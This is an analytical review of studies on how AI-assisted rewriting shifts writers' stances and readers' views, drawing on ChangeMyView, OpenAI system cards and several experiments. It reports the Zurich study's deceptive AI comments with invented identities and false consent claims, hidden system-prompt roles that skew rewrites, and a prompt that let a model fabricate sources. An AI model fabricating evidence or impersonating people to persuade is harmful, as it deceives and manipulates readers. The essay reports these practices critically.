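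The researchers chose texts that already contained persuasion, so the score had more room to fall than to rise. A paraphrase of a dry text might not become less persuasive. But the result suggests that asking a model simply to paraphrase a forceful argument may tone it down.

Toning an argument down can also weaken its claims. The words most typical of rewrites prompted to be less persuasive included "might", "some" and "potentially", compared with "must", "every" and "absolutely" in the more persuasive versions. Changing "every reactor is a danger" to "some reactors are potentially dangerous" makes the sentence sound less persuasive by giving up most of the claim. Pauli and colleagues measured only persuasive language, not whether each rewrite kept its meaning or invented anything.

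The effect also depends on the system prompt, a standing instruction that developers can put before the user's request and that the writer may never see. With the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", Llama 3's paraphrases were less persuasive than the originals. When the system prompt cast the model as a tabloid journalist, most of its paraphrases were more persuasive, although the user's request was the same. Among right-leaning political roles, more extreme roles produced more persuasive language, and only the centre-right politician's paraphrases were less persuasive than the originals on average. A writing tool with a hidden role could therefore push many users' texts in the same direction while appearing only to reword them.

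The calmer paraphrases seem to conflict with Belem and colleagues' finding that paraphrases of scientific findings more often gained certainty than lost it. Models may move different kinds of writing towards the same middle, making cautious findings firmer and heated rhetoric calmer. The narrower range of styles in the study by Sourati and colleagues fits this explanation. But certainty and persuasive language differ, and nobody has tested the explanation on one set of texts with the same models.

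### When people hand over more of the writing

If models pull arguments towards the middle, the effect should be larger when people let them write more of the text. Abdulhai and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 100 American adults, who each wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write alone and 55 to write with GPT-4o-mini available. In the second group, 28 people generated little or none of their text with the model, and 27 used it heavily. GPT-4o then classified each essay as for, against or neutral.

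The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among the heavy users than in the control group. If the published significance test compared these shares, its result implies that about 42% of the control group's essays were neutral (roughly 19 of 45), against 71% of the heavy users' (roughly 19 of 27). With those counts, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant if GPT-4o had classified two of the heavy users' neutral essays differently.

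The more serious problem is that participants chose how heavily to use the model. People with no strong view about money may have been the most willing to let it write for them, in which case they would have produced neutral essays anyway. Random assignment would guard against this in a comparison between all 55 people with access to the model and the 45 without it, but not in one that leaves out the 28 light users. The questionnaire before the task also didn't cover people's views on money and happiness, so it can't show whose stance changed.

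In one of the printed transcripts, a heavy user told the model to write an introduction with the thesis that people need some money to meet their basic needs but that money alone can't bring true happiness. The finished essay appears among the examples as a neutral, balanced take, but the user had asked for that position.

Abdulhai and colleagues also compared two reviews of each paper in a set submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, one written by a person and one that software had identified as written by a model. The models' reviews gave higher scores and commented less on clarity. In the abstract the difference in scores is a full point, but the averages in the results are 4.43 and 4.13. The models wrote these reviews instead of editing them, so the comparison doesn't show that a model changed what a reviewer had meant to say.

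The heavy users' own answers are better evidence that something was lost. They rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than the control group did, yet they were about as satisfied, which suggests that writers' satisfaction is a poor guide to whether the model has changed their voice. People who used the model mainly for information or advice gave answers similar to those of people who wrote alone, and their essays were also closer to the control group's on the embedding map. These groups were self-selected too, so this doesn't prove that asking for advice is safer than asking for text.

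## Whether rewrites persuade more because they change what was said

A rewrite may persuade more readers than the original because it expresses the author's case better, or because it makes a different case, with a stronger claim or reasons the author never gave. Röttger and colleagues have come closest to finding out which, in five studies of British adults. In the first three, they measured how AI assistance changes readers' impressions of a writer and tried to limit the change. In the last two, run in June 2026, they tested whether AI-assisted text also wins more trust and changes more opinions.

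### How readers saw the writers

In the main study, each of the 1,501 writers responded to three political propositions from a list of 100. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o wrote a version of the response from the writer's agreement rating, bullet points or full paragraph, and about ten readers rated each text on 29 dimensions. The main study and two follow-up studies included 2,939 writers and 11,091 readers in total.

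AI-assisted text seemed about 23 points more informative and about 9 points clearer, which were larger shifts than those in extremity and confidence, both under 8 points. Its writers also came across as friendlier, more optimistic and less angry, and the odds of readers placing them in a higher education bracket were about five times as high.

The three models distorted impressions by almost the same amount. What they received from the writer mattered much more.

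| What the model received | Average distortion across 20 scales (points) |
|---|---|
| The agreement rating only | 10.2 |
| Bullet points | 9.8 |
| The full paragraph, to "improve" | 5.9 |
| The full paragraph, to "rewrite" | 4.5 |

Giving the model the writer's sentences cut the distortion by about half, but giving it the writer's reasons hardly reduced it. A list of reasons doesn't show how strongly someone holds a view or how they would word it, so the model has to supply both.

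People who write badly may misrepresent their own opinions, so a rewrite that differs from the writer's own paragraph doesn't necessarily misrepresent the writer. Writers often said the AI version reflected their opinion better. The researchers compared readers' impressions of the writers' opinions with the writers' own answers to the same questions. Readers' impressions were less accurate when they saw the AI-assisted text, so on the whole the models were not just correcting clumsy writing.

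The writers did little to prevent this. They chose their own paragraph over the AI version in only 16% of cases, and they seldom edited the AI version or made more than minor changes when they did. In *Do We Write What AI Tells Us To?*, Saumure and Meyer showed people ChatGPT revisions of their own messages that were more positive or more negative than the originals. The revisions substantially influenced what people went on to write, so writers may accept a change of opinion as well as a change of style.

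### Which paragraphs changed readers' views

For the persuasion study, Röttger and colleagues used pairs of paragraphs in which the model had worked from bullet points. They dropped the pairs where the writer preferred their own version. They measured distortion in each remaining pair as the average absolute difference between the two paragraphs' ratings on the 20 scales, then kept the 200 pairs with the most distortion and the 200 with the least.

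A new group of 7,996 readers each read five paragraphs on different propositions: one human and one AI-assisted paragraph from the high-distortion pairs, one of each from the low-distortion pairs, and one on an irrelevant subject such as coral reefs. They rated their agreement with each proposition before and after reading, and the researchers measured how far each reader moved towards the paragraph's position.

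Another 802 readers played a trust game with paragraphs from the same pairs. In each round, a reader had 20p and could give any part of it to the paragraph's author. Readers believed the author would receive three times that amount and choose how much to return, so giving more showed more trust. In fact, there was no live author, and the researchers always returned one and a half times what the reader gave. The table shows how much better the AI-assisted paragraphs did than the human ones.

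| Outcome | All pairs | Low distortion | High distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra shift in readers' views, in points out of 100 | 1.41 | No detectable difference | 2.87 |
| Extra money given, out of 20p | 1.56p | 0.58p | 2.49p |

Readers got their paragraphs at random, so this is good evidence that the AI-assisted paragraphs caused more persuasion than the human ones. But the overall figure of 1.41 is an average of two extremes, so it may not be the effect of a typical AI-assisted paragraph. In the low-distortion pairs the advantage was close to zero, even though readers still trusted the AI-assisted writers slightly more.

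### Why distortion may not be the cause

The researchers think the pattern suggests that the effects come from distortive AI specifically, not from AI assistance in general. However, they sorted existing pairs by how far apart the two paragraphs were rather than assigning distortion at random, and pairs that are far apart differ from the others in other ways too.

Distortion was larger where the writer's own text was weaker. AI-assisted paragraphs resembled one another more than human ones did. For example, the standard deviation of ratings for the writer's confidence was 20.5 for AI-assisted text and 24.1 for human text. If a model brings nearly everyone's writing to a similar level, the weakest paragraphs change the most.

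The result could arise solely because the human paragraphs were less persuasive in the high-distortion group. For example, AI-assisted paragraphs might shift readers by 4 points in both groups, while human paragraphs shift them by 4 points in the low-distortion group but only 1 in the high-distortion group. The AI advantage would then be 0 in the low-distortion group and 3 in the high-distortion group, close to what the study found, even though the AI text was equally persuasive in both. Comparing each kind of paragraph with the irrelevant one would help to distinguish this from the case where distortion makes AI text more persuasive.

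The distortion index also combines different kinds of changes. Based on the average shifts in the main study, informativeness made up about a seventh of the total, while extremity of stance made up only about 3%. A pair may therefore score high on distortion because the model gave many more reasons than the writer did. Adding reasons changes what was said without exaggerating it, and experiments with persuasive chatbots have linked more information to more persuasion.

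Measuring the effect of each scale separately would only partly help, because readers' impressions tend to be correlated. Writers who seemed more extreme also tended to seem more confident (a correlation of 0.60), clearer (0.52) and more knowledgeable (0.28).

Finally, the models wrote these paragraphs by expanding bullet points, which distorted impressions about twice as much as rewriting a full paragraph did. Rewriting a complete draft might therefore produce less distortion and less extra persuasion. The study gives good reason to suspect that AI text persuades partly by saying more than the writer did, but it doesn't show that overstating the writer's stance causes the extra persuasion.

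### When only the wording changes

*The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) tests the effect of wording more directly, using 20 complaints sent to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The researchers used ChatGPT to edit each complaint for clarity, coherence or professionalism while trying to keep the facts the same. In two experiments, about 300 people each rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to offer compensation. Editing raised the ratings by 0.31 among members of the public and by 0.32 among people who had worked in finance.

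A third experiment, with 406 people who had worked in finance, used 50 other complaints edited for clarity. This time the edited versions were about as long as the originals, and the effect fell to 0.17. The extra length of the earlier edits may explain part of their larger effects, though the complaints were also different.

In a pilot study, complaints that had won money scored 0.53 higher than complaints that had not. The effects of better wording were between about a third and three-fifths of that difference.

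This shows an effect of wording alone only to the extent that the facts stayed the same. The pilot test measured how well the edited complaints read, not whether they kept every fact. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had two models rewrite complaints from the same public database in 36 styles, with an instruction to preserve every fact. Two other models checked a sample of the rewrites. One flagged 3.3% of them for a change that could affect the outcome, and the other flagged 11.7%. If one edited complaint in ten gained a fact worth a full point on the compensation scale, the average would rise by 0.1. Errors at this rate might explain some of the 0.17, but probably not all of it.

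Shin and colleagues also studied real outcomes, and estimated that using a language model raised a consumer's chance of getting relief by 6.9 percentage points. They tried to hold the content constant with sentence embeddings, but these can miss a negation or a changed number, so the experiments are better evidence about the effect of wording.

Better wording, then, probably has some effect of its own. But someone judging a stranger's complaint usually has no prior view of the case, while a reader with a settled opinion on immigration may care less about how clearly the other side writes.

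### Trying to keep the writer's stance

Warning writers that the models might overstate their stance had made no reliable difference, so Röttger and colleagues tried to change the models' output in a third study, with 769 new writers and 2,543 readers. The models worked only from bullet points, which produce more distortion, and without any remedy they made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme.

The first remedy added 113 words to the prompt, telling the model that AI assistance makes writers look more extreme, that most writers dislike this, and that it should not distort their stance. The distortion fell only to 6.2 points, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

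The second remedy worked better. It generated several paragraphs and chose between them in three steps:

1. A model trained on readers' ratings from the main study predicts, from the bullet points, how readers would place the paragraph the writer would have written alone. This gives $s_{\text{own}}$, on a scale from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly for).
2. A second model predicts how readers would place each AI paragraph, $s_{\text{AI}}$.
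3. The system compares how far the two predictions are from the neutral midpoint,

$$\delta = |s_{\text{AI}} - 50| - |s_{\text{own}} - 50|$$

and picks the paragraph with the smallest penalty. The penalty is 0.688 times the size of $\delta$ if the paragraph is too extreme, and 0.448 times its size if it is too moderate. The weights reflect how many writers objected to each kind of error.

If the writer's own paragraph would have scored 72, an AI paragraph at 80 is 8 points too extreme and gets a penalty of 5.5. One at 62 is 10 points too moderate but gets a penalty of only 4.5, so the system ranks it higher. The formula also doesn't account for which side a paragraph is on. A paragraph at 28 argues the opposite case as strongly as one at 72, and its penalty is zero. This may rarely matter, because the candidates all come from the writer's own bullet points, but a separate check of stance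 would be sensible.

Choosing between paragraphs cut the stance distortion by 54.6%, to 3.4 points. But writers preferred the AI version to their own in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. The chosen paragraphs also gained less in qualities that writers like. The gains in apparent confidence and clarity were each about 27% smaller, and the gain in apparent knowledge was about 17% smaller.

A company that wants people to use its writing tool therefore has little reason to adopt this remedy. Weighted rewards have a similar problem, because a gain on one measure can offset a loss of meaning. Here the writers themselves accepted the loss, since most of them disliked the idea of seeming more extreme but liked the text that made them seem so.

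Comparing paragraphs with and without the remedy could also be a better test of what persuades readers. The researchers assigned the remedy at random, so the comparison would not depend on sorting pairs by the quality of the human text. The persuasion study used only paragraphs from the main study. The comparison would still not isolate the effect of stance, because the remedy also made the text less clear.

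### Politer messages that changed no views

In an earlier experiment, rewriting improved how people felt about a conversation without persuading them. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, paired 1,574 Americans who disagreed about gun laws and had them chat online. In some pairs, GPT-3 intercepted every other message from one of the two people and suggested three alternatives. One restated the partner's view, one acknowledged it as legitimate, and one was more polite. The sender could use a suggestion, edit it, or send the original message.

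People accepted two-thirds of the suggestions. The accepted versions contained more positive emotion, agreement, acknowledgement and hedging than the originals. The mix of topics didn't change, which Argyle and colleagues take as a sign that the assistant kept the content. But topic is a weak test of meaning, because a message can still be about background checks while the extra hedges and agreement weaken the sender's position.

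The effects were clearest for the partner of the person with the assistant. Partners who had received at least one rephrased message rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher for feeling respected and understood. They were also about 2.5 points more willing to respect opponents' views in general, or about 6 points in chats that ran to full length. Neither person's views on gun policy changed more than in chats without the assistant. Nearly three months later, the researchers could no longer detect the other effects.

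The result is relevant to Daniel Dennett's advice to restate an opponent's view fairly before criticising it. The messages made people feel better understood, but feeling understood did not lead them to change their minds. The messages weren't meant to persuade, though, and the experiment didn't test what happens when a strong argument follows a fair restatement.

This experiment and the persuasion study can't establish that tone changes feelings while content changes opinions, though their results fit that view. GPT-3's suggestions made messages more hedged, whereas the later models made writers seem more confident, so the experiments changed tone in nearly opposite ways. They also differed in topic, format and country.

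### Neutral essays and extreme writers

Abdulhai and colleagues found more neutral essays among people who relied heavily on a chatbot, while Röttger and colleagues found that AI assistance made writers seem more extreme. The most likely explanation is that the models received different input. In the British studies, people stated a position before the model wrote anything, and the model received that position as a rating, a list of reasons or a paragraph. Models tend to overstate a moderate view in a prompt. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for plain agreement, it usually expressed strong agreement.

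In the essay experiment, people started from an open question, whether money leads to happiness, and didn't have to take a side first. A model with no side to argue often writes a balanced text, as GPT did for most of the Swedish policy proposals. "Up to a point" is also a more natural answer to that question than to a proposition that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory.

The studies also used different methods. The British researchers compared two texts by the same writer, and human readers placed each on a scale. The essay experiment compared different people, and its heavy users had chosen to use the model heavily, so its evidence for a shift towards neutrality is weaker. A fairer comparison would give everyone the same question and have a random half tell the model their position before it writes.

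A study of Reddit also suggests that models follow whatever stance they are given. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) analysed millions of comments from the site's largest political forum. After ChatGPT's release, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative. The average shift would move a typical author into the most extreme 30% of their own side. Comments also became less toxic and less hostile.

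Comments that were probably written with a model's help tended to move towards the stance of the post they answered. This reinforced the shared view when the commenter was on the same side as the post, and softened the disagreement when they weren't. Someone who asks a model to help answer an opponent may therefore get a milder counter-argument than they wanted.

This evidence is indirect. The researchers couldn't see who had used ChatGPT, so they inferred it from features such as comment length and how predictable the wording was. They measured political slant by counting phrases that each party uses in Congress. A model that writes more like a politician could raise that score without making anyone's view more extreme.

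### How to separate wording from content

A better experiment would vary the wording and the content separately. It could use six versions of each argument. The versions shown here use the nuclear sentence, but real tests would need whole paragraphs.

| Content | Author's wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| As the author wrote it | Nuclear power should not be expanded because its waste stays radioactive for thousands of years. | Nuclear waste stays radioactive for thousands of years, which is why we should not expand nuclear power. |
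| Stronger claim | Nuclear power should be abolished because its waste stays radioactive for thousands of years. | Nuclear waste stays radioactive for thousands of years, which is why we should abolish nuclear power. |
| Extra reason | Nuclear power should not be expanded because its waste stays radioactive for thousands of years and its plants take too long to build. | Nuclear waste stays radioactive for thousands of years and nuclear plants take too long to build, which is why we should not expand nuclear power. |

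Exaggeration and added reasons have separate rows because the distortion index combined them. Each reader would see one version, chosen at random, except for some who would see an irrelevant text.

Take just the first two rows, and let $m_{00}$ be the average shift in readers' views after the original. Let $m_{10}$ be the shift when only the wording changes, $m_{01}$ when only the content changes, and $m_{11}$ when both do. The total gain from a free rewrite is then

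$$m_{11} - m_{00} = \underbrace{(m_{10} - m_{00})}_{\text{wording}} + \underbrace{(m_{01} - m_{00})}_{\text{content}} + \underbrace{(m_{11} - m_{10} - m_{01} + m_{00})}_{\text{combination}}$$

If the original argument shifted readers' opinions by 2 points, a version with only new wording by 3, a version with only new content by 4, and a version with both by 6, the total gain would be 4 points. Wording would account for 1 point, content for 2, and the combination of the two for 1. The combination might add a point because, for example, readers accept a stronger claim more easily from someone who writes well.

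Producing the six versions is the hard part. In one attempt, *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) used software to separate style from content in 20,000 news headlines, but it did not work very well. The "style" the system learned was mostly each headline's grammatical structure. People would therefore have to check every version against a list of the author's claims and discard any reworded version that added or lost one.

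Priest's study is a useful model for the design. He changed the style of complaints while trying to preserve the facts, and separately changed the facts of some complaints while trying to preserve the style. The three AI systems that decided the complaints responded at least 49 times as strongly to the facts as to the style. Human readers may respond differently, but the same design would work for them. In one of the systems, most of the variation between versions of a complaint came from sources other than the intended style, including which model did the rewriting. An experiment with people should therefore use more than one rewriting model.

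A model asked to make a claim stronger will probably also tidy the prose, which could itself make the argument more persuasive. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by rewriting twice. The paper studies reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, but the same method could work with human readers. A model would first rewrite an argument to make its claim stronger, then rewrite the result to restore the original strength. Readers would see one of the two rewrites and never the original. Both would have the same tidier prose, so a difference in persuasion should come from the strength of the claim.

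The method assumes that the model's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effects simply add to the effect of the claim. The first assumption is doubtful for arguments, because a model may add vivid details when it strengthens a claim and leave them in when it weakens the claim again. The same check against the author's list of claims would catch this.

The experiment would be large but practical. If readers' shifts had a standard deviation of 15 points, about 3,500 readings of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1 point. Six versions would need 21,000 readings, about half as many as in the British persuasion study. The readings should be spread over enough arguments that a few unusual ones couldn't decide the result. Each argument's author should also say which versions they would sign, because a more persuasive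 version is no use to an author who wouldn't publish it.

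## Testing whether written arguments change readers' views

To separate the effect of a rewrite's wording from that of its content, researchers need to measure how much a text changes readers' views. Asking readers what they think of the text is a poor substitute.

### Turning answers into an effect

The standard experiment has five steps:

1. Each participant states a view on a scale, such as support for expanding nuclear power from 0 to 100.
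2. Software assigns each person a text at random, so that the groups are alike on average in everything else.
3. One group gets a control text that has nothing to do with the issue.
4. Everyone answers the original question again.
5. The researchers subtract the control group's average change from the average change in each of the other groups.

Here is an example with invented figures, for two groups of 400 people.

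| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument for expansion | 42.0 | 46.5 | +4.5 |
| Text about beekeeping | 42.4 | 43.4 | +1.0 |

The argument's effect is 4.5 − 1.0 = 3.5 points. Without the beekeepers as a comparison, the researchers would have attributed all 4.5 points to the argument, including the 1.0 point that came from people answering a little differently the second time.

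To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the effect by a standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ. If the readers' views have a standard deviation of 25 points, then

$$d = \frac{3.5}{25} = 0.14$$

Some researchers divide by the standard deviation of the *changes* instead, which is usually smaller because most people's second answer is close to their first. If it were 12 points here, the same data would give an effect size of 0.29. Two published effect sizes can therefore differ by a factor of two even if the arguments were equally persuasive.

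Recording readers' views before they see the argument makes the experiment much more sensitive. In this example, the estimated effect is 3.5 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7. Comparing only the "after" answers would give an estimate of 3.1 points with a margin of 3.5, so the true effect could easily be zero. But people who have just stated a view may stick to it, or may guess what the researchers hope to see.

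The choice of readers also matters. A counter-argument is meant for people who hold the view it attacks, but an average over all readers includes many who already agree with the counter-argument.

### Single messages from models and from people

*Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, an early study that Anthropic published in April 2024, used 56 claims on 28 topics on which few people have settled opinions, such as ethical rules for space exploration. For each claim, three people competing for a bonus wrote arguments of about 250 words, and several Claude models wrote theirs from four different prompts. The 3,832 participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it, and then rated their support again.

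Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model at the time, changed readers' views about as much as the human writers did. The human arguments scored slightly higher, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Each generation of models also did better than the one before. The most effective prompt let the model make up facts and sources, so a test of attitude change will favour fabrication unless someone also checks the facts.

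As a control, some readers saw arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and barely changed their answers. But people with a vague opinion about space ethics may well answer differently the second time even without being persuaded, which is unlikely for a fact they are certain of. Asking the same space ethics question after a neutral text would have measured that drift. Without this measurement, the estimated size of the shifts is less reliable, but the comparison between writers is less affected because every writer's readers answered the same kinds of question.

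*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) used a stronger design. It reports three preregistered experiments with 4,829 Americans in late 2022. Participants read either a message of roughly 200 words supporting a policy or a control text on a subject such as the history of skiing. GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 wrote some of the messages, and members of the public wrote others, with $100 offered for the most persuasive. In a third version, other people picked the most promising of five model-written messages. The table shows how much more each kind of message increased support than the control text did, in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

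| Policy | Model's message | Person's message | Model's message picked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking ban in public places | 3.62 | 3.36 | 5.04 |
| Assault weapons ban | 1.81 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| One of four other policies | 3.15 | not tested | not tested |

The models and the people did about equally well. The models scored 0.26 points higher in the first experiment and the people scored 0.52 points higher in the second, but chance could explain either difference. Picking the best of five added 0.94 points on average, which was just short of statistical significance.

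About 94% of those who read a model's message assumed that a person had written it. Even so, readers thought the models' messages came from better-informed, more logical and less angry authors, and that people's messages used more stories. Messages can evidently differ in style and still change readers' views by similar amounts.

Bai and colleagues also found, in an exploratory analysis of the first two experiments, that the models' messages moved strong Democrats about 5 points more than strong Republicans. The messages also worked better on people who already supported the policy. Both policies are more popular with Democrats, so some of the average effect came from pushing people further in a direction they already leaned, which is much easier than persuading people who disagree, as a counter-argument is meant to do.

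The human writers in both studies were amateurs. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* compared GPT-4 with professional persuaders in an experiment with 4,955 people. GPT-4 was as persuasive as the professionals overall and more persuasive on some issues. Telling it to imitate the language and beliefs of a political party made no significant difference.

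### Combining the experiments

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, combined 12 comparisons between models and people from seven studies with 17,422 participants. Two of the comparisons came from the experiments by Bai and colleagues. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. If views have a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference is half a point, and the interval runs from about 1 point in favour of people to about 2 points in favour of models.

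This figure doesn't mean that the texts had almost no effect. It compares model-written persuasion with human persuasion, and both can move readers.

The average also covers very different experiments. About 76% of the variation between the results reflected real differences rather than chance. Five of the 12 comparisons used conversations and seven used single texts. Two of the seven measured only how effective people thought a vaccination message was. The search for studies ended in May 2025, so the newest model included was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is long out of date.

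Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain why the results differed. Single texts did slightly worse than conversations, but the difference was far from significant. When the analysis also accounted for the model and the subject, the disadvantage of single texts grew to 0.49 standard deviations. That would be a very large effect, but the analysis estimated six numbers from only 12 results, and the researchers warn that it may be fitting noise. An older and broader meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, covered 121 experiments with many kinds of AI communicators, including virtual assistants and robot journalists. It also found no overall difference between AI and humans.

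### Whether better models write more persuasive texts

Anthropic's results suggested that each generation of models is more persuasive than the last. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024) gave a reason to expect this rise to level off. Larger models were more persuasive mainly because they wrote coherently and stayed on topic, and once a model does both reliably, making it larger adds little persuasiveness. The findings are compatible because newer generations differ from older ones in training as well as size.

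*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, from October 2026, directly tested the effect of training. It assigned 835 Americans to five groups. One group read neutral texts, and the other four read texts adapted to the reader's profile, written by GPT-4 or by one of three versions of a small Llama model. All participants gave their positions on ten divisive issues before and after reading.

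The first version of the Llama model was trained on text from conspiracy websites, which stopped it from refusing to write persuasive text. The second was also trained on the arguments from Anthropic's 2024 experiment, and its texts changed readers' attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than the first version's did. A third version was trained to prefer the arguments that had changed the views of Anthropic's readers most, but this made no noticeable difference (0.03). The 0.30 is the difference between two trained models, not the effect of reading a persuasive text instead of a neutral one.

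GPT-4's texts did no better than the neutral ones (−0.01). But with about 167 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly ±0.2 standard deviations, so the test could easily have missed an effect as small as those Bai and colleagues measured.

Adapting a text to its readers may not make it much more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither customised messages nor interactive ones were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

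Researchers now test the strongest models mostly in conversation, as in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). The best recent evidence on single texts is the persuasion experiment by Röttger and colleagues, but models from 2024 and 2025 wrote its AI-assisted paragraphs. None of these experiments measured the effect of a single text by a leading model of late 2026.

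### What a delta records

On the forum ChangeMyView, a person who posts an opinion can reply with a "delta" (Δ) to any comment that changed their view. The forum is therefore a rare source of arguments with a known effect on someone who held the opposing view.

A delta is a coarse measure. It is the same whether the poster gave up the whole position or conceded one detail. It records the reaction of one person, who is unusual in having invited disagreement. The absence of a delta means little, because the poster may not have read the comment or may have already been persuaded by another one. There is also no control group, so nobody knows what the poster would have thought after a day without replies.

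### OpenAI's use of the forum

OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* describes a test built from these posts. OpenAI had its models write replies to existing posts and collected persuasive human replies for comparison. Human evaluators then rated single replies from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness, giving 3,000 ratings in total. GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all scored around the 80th to 90th percentile, meaning that a randomly chosen reply by the model had an 80% to 90% chance of being rated higher than a randomly chosen human one.

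The evaluators hadn't written the posts, and they didn't report any change in their own views. The test therefore used ChangeMyView's posts without the site's main advantage, which is that the person who wrote a post judges whether a reply changed their view.

A percentile also doesn't directly measure the size of a difference. If both sets of ratings followed bell curves of equal width, a chance of 80% to 90% would correspond to a gap of 1.2 to 1.8 standard deviations. The meta-analysis found a gap of 0.02 in studies that mostly measured people's views or behaviour. The models and texts differed, and a standard deviation of ratings isn't the same as a standard deviation of attitudes. Even so, a model can have a very large lead in ratings in one kind of test while the average lead in another kind is close to zero.

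OpenAI used the evaluation only briefly. The *GPT-4.5 system card*, from February 2025, left it out and kept only two persuasion tests, both games between language models. In one, a model plays a con artist asking another for money, and in the other it tries to trick its opponent into saying a code word. The company wrote that it was reconsidering its approach because real-world risk also depends on how someone personalises persuasive text, distributes it and repeats it over time.

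OpenAI dropped persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, in a revision dated 15 April 2025 that lists three areas to monitor. It said it would handle the risk through other measures, including its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk.

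### The undisclosed Zurich experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested arguments on ChangeMyView's own posters instead of outside raters, but didn't ask their permission. In April 2025, the forum's moderators revealed that the researchers had posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there over several months. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. Some accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers used a second model to guess the poster's age, gender and politics from their posting history.

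The posters hadn't agreed to take part and had no chance to withdraw, but in one prompt the researchers told the model that the users had given informed consent. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The researchers defended the project as socially important and said they had reviewed every comment before posting it. After the public outcry, they decided not to publish.

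Their draft summary reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate. The ethical failure doesn't make that number false, but the comparison is hard to interpret because the human rate came from ordinary commenters, who chose which posts to answer and how much effort to put in. A fair comparison would have randomly assigned each post to get a human or an AI reply.

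The false identities are a bigger problem. A poster who changes their mind after reading a survivor's account is responding partly to testimony, and here the testimony was invented. Nobody can tell how many deltas the same arguments would have received if the commenter had claimed no special experience. At least some of those comments were manipulation under Simon's distinction between persuasion and manipulation, so even a perfectly measured effect wouldn't show how persuasive honest AI arguments are.

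### Why readers' preferences can mislead

A safer approach is to use old ChangeMyView posts and ask other people which reply would have worked. *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026, first published in 2025) did this with 100 posts. For each post, three crowdworkers compared a human comment that had earned a delta with a reply by GPT-3.5 Turbo, and chose the one more likely to change the poster's view. The majority chose the model's reply for 83 of the posts. The crowdworkers agreed with one another fairly well (0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement).

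Yet the human comment had helped change the poster's mind, and nobody knows whether the model's reply would have. As Dönmez and Falenska acknowledge, the crowdworkers were guessing how a stranger would react. Even if they agreed closely with one another, they could all be wrong about the poster.

Their own opinions also seem to have influenced the guesses. A majority agreed with 92 of the model's replies, compared with 66 of the human comments. In 42 cases the majority agreed with only one of the two, and in 37 of those it also chose that one as more convincing.

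The texts give another reason for doubt. Dönmez and Falenska used classifiers to detect what each message conveyed socially. Human comments that earned deltas were more likely than others to convey knowledge, or similarity between writer and reader. Replies from the three models they tested conveyed both less often than those comments did. Nearly all of the models' replies expressed trust in the poster, often with an opening such as "I understand your perspective", which was uncommon in the human comments. People may have chosen the model's replies because they were pleasant and polished, not because they had the qualities that usually change minds on the forum.

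The human comments also had a disadvantage. When a poster awarded a delta after a long exchange, Dönmez and Falenska counted all of the commenter's earlier comments in it as having changed the poster's view. Some of these were probably just one step in a conversation and looked weak on their own.

Verma and colleagues tested the same model, GPT-3.5, and got the opposite result, with readers preferring the human replies. The two studies used different prompts, instructions to readers and human texts. If preferences can reverse between such similar comparisons, they are an unreliable way to predict whose mind will change.

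Collecting preferences is still useful because it can identify replies that readers find rude or confusing, and a reply that nobody wants to read won't persuade anyone. But preferences only rank replies, and the preferred reply might shift its readers' views by 5 points or not at all.

### Models as judges of persuasion

Many systems in earlier sections use a language model to score persuasiveness, because experiments with people are slow and expensive. Anthropic tried scoring with models in 2024 and found that the scores correlated poorly with how much people's views shifted. It suggested that models might score their own arguments higher or agree too readily with whatever text they are given.

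*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, August 2026) compared models' judgements with deltas awarded on ChangeMyView. The study used 3,016 pairs of replies to posts there. In each pair, one reply had earned a delta by itself and the other, from the same discussion, had not. Eight models played the part of the poster, read each reply separately and decided whether it had changed their view.

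The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

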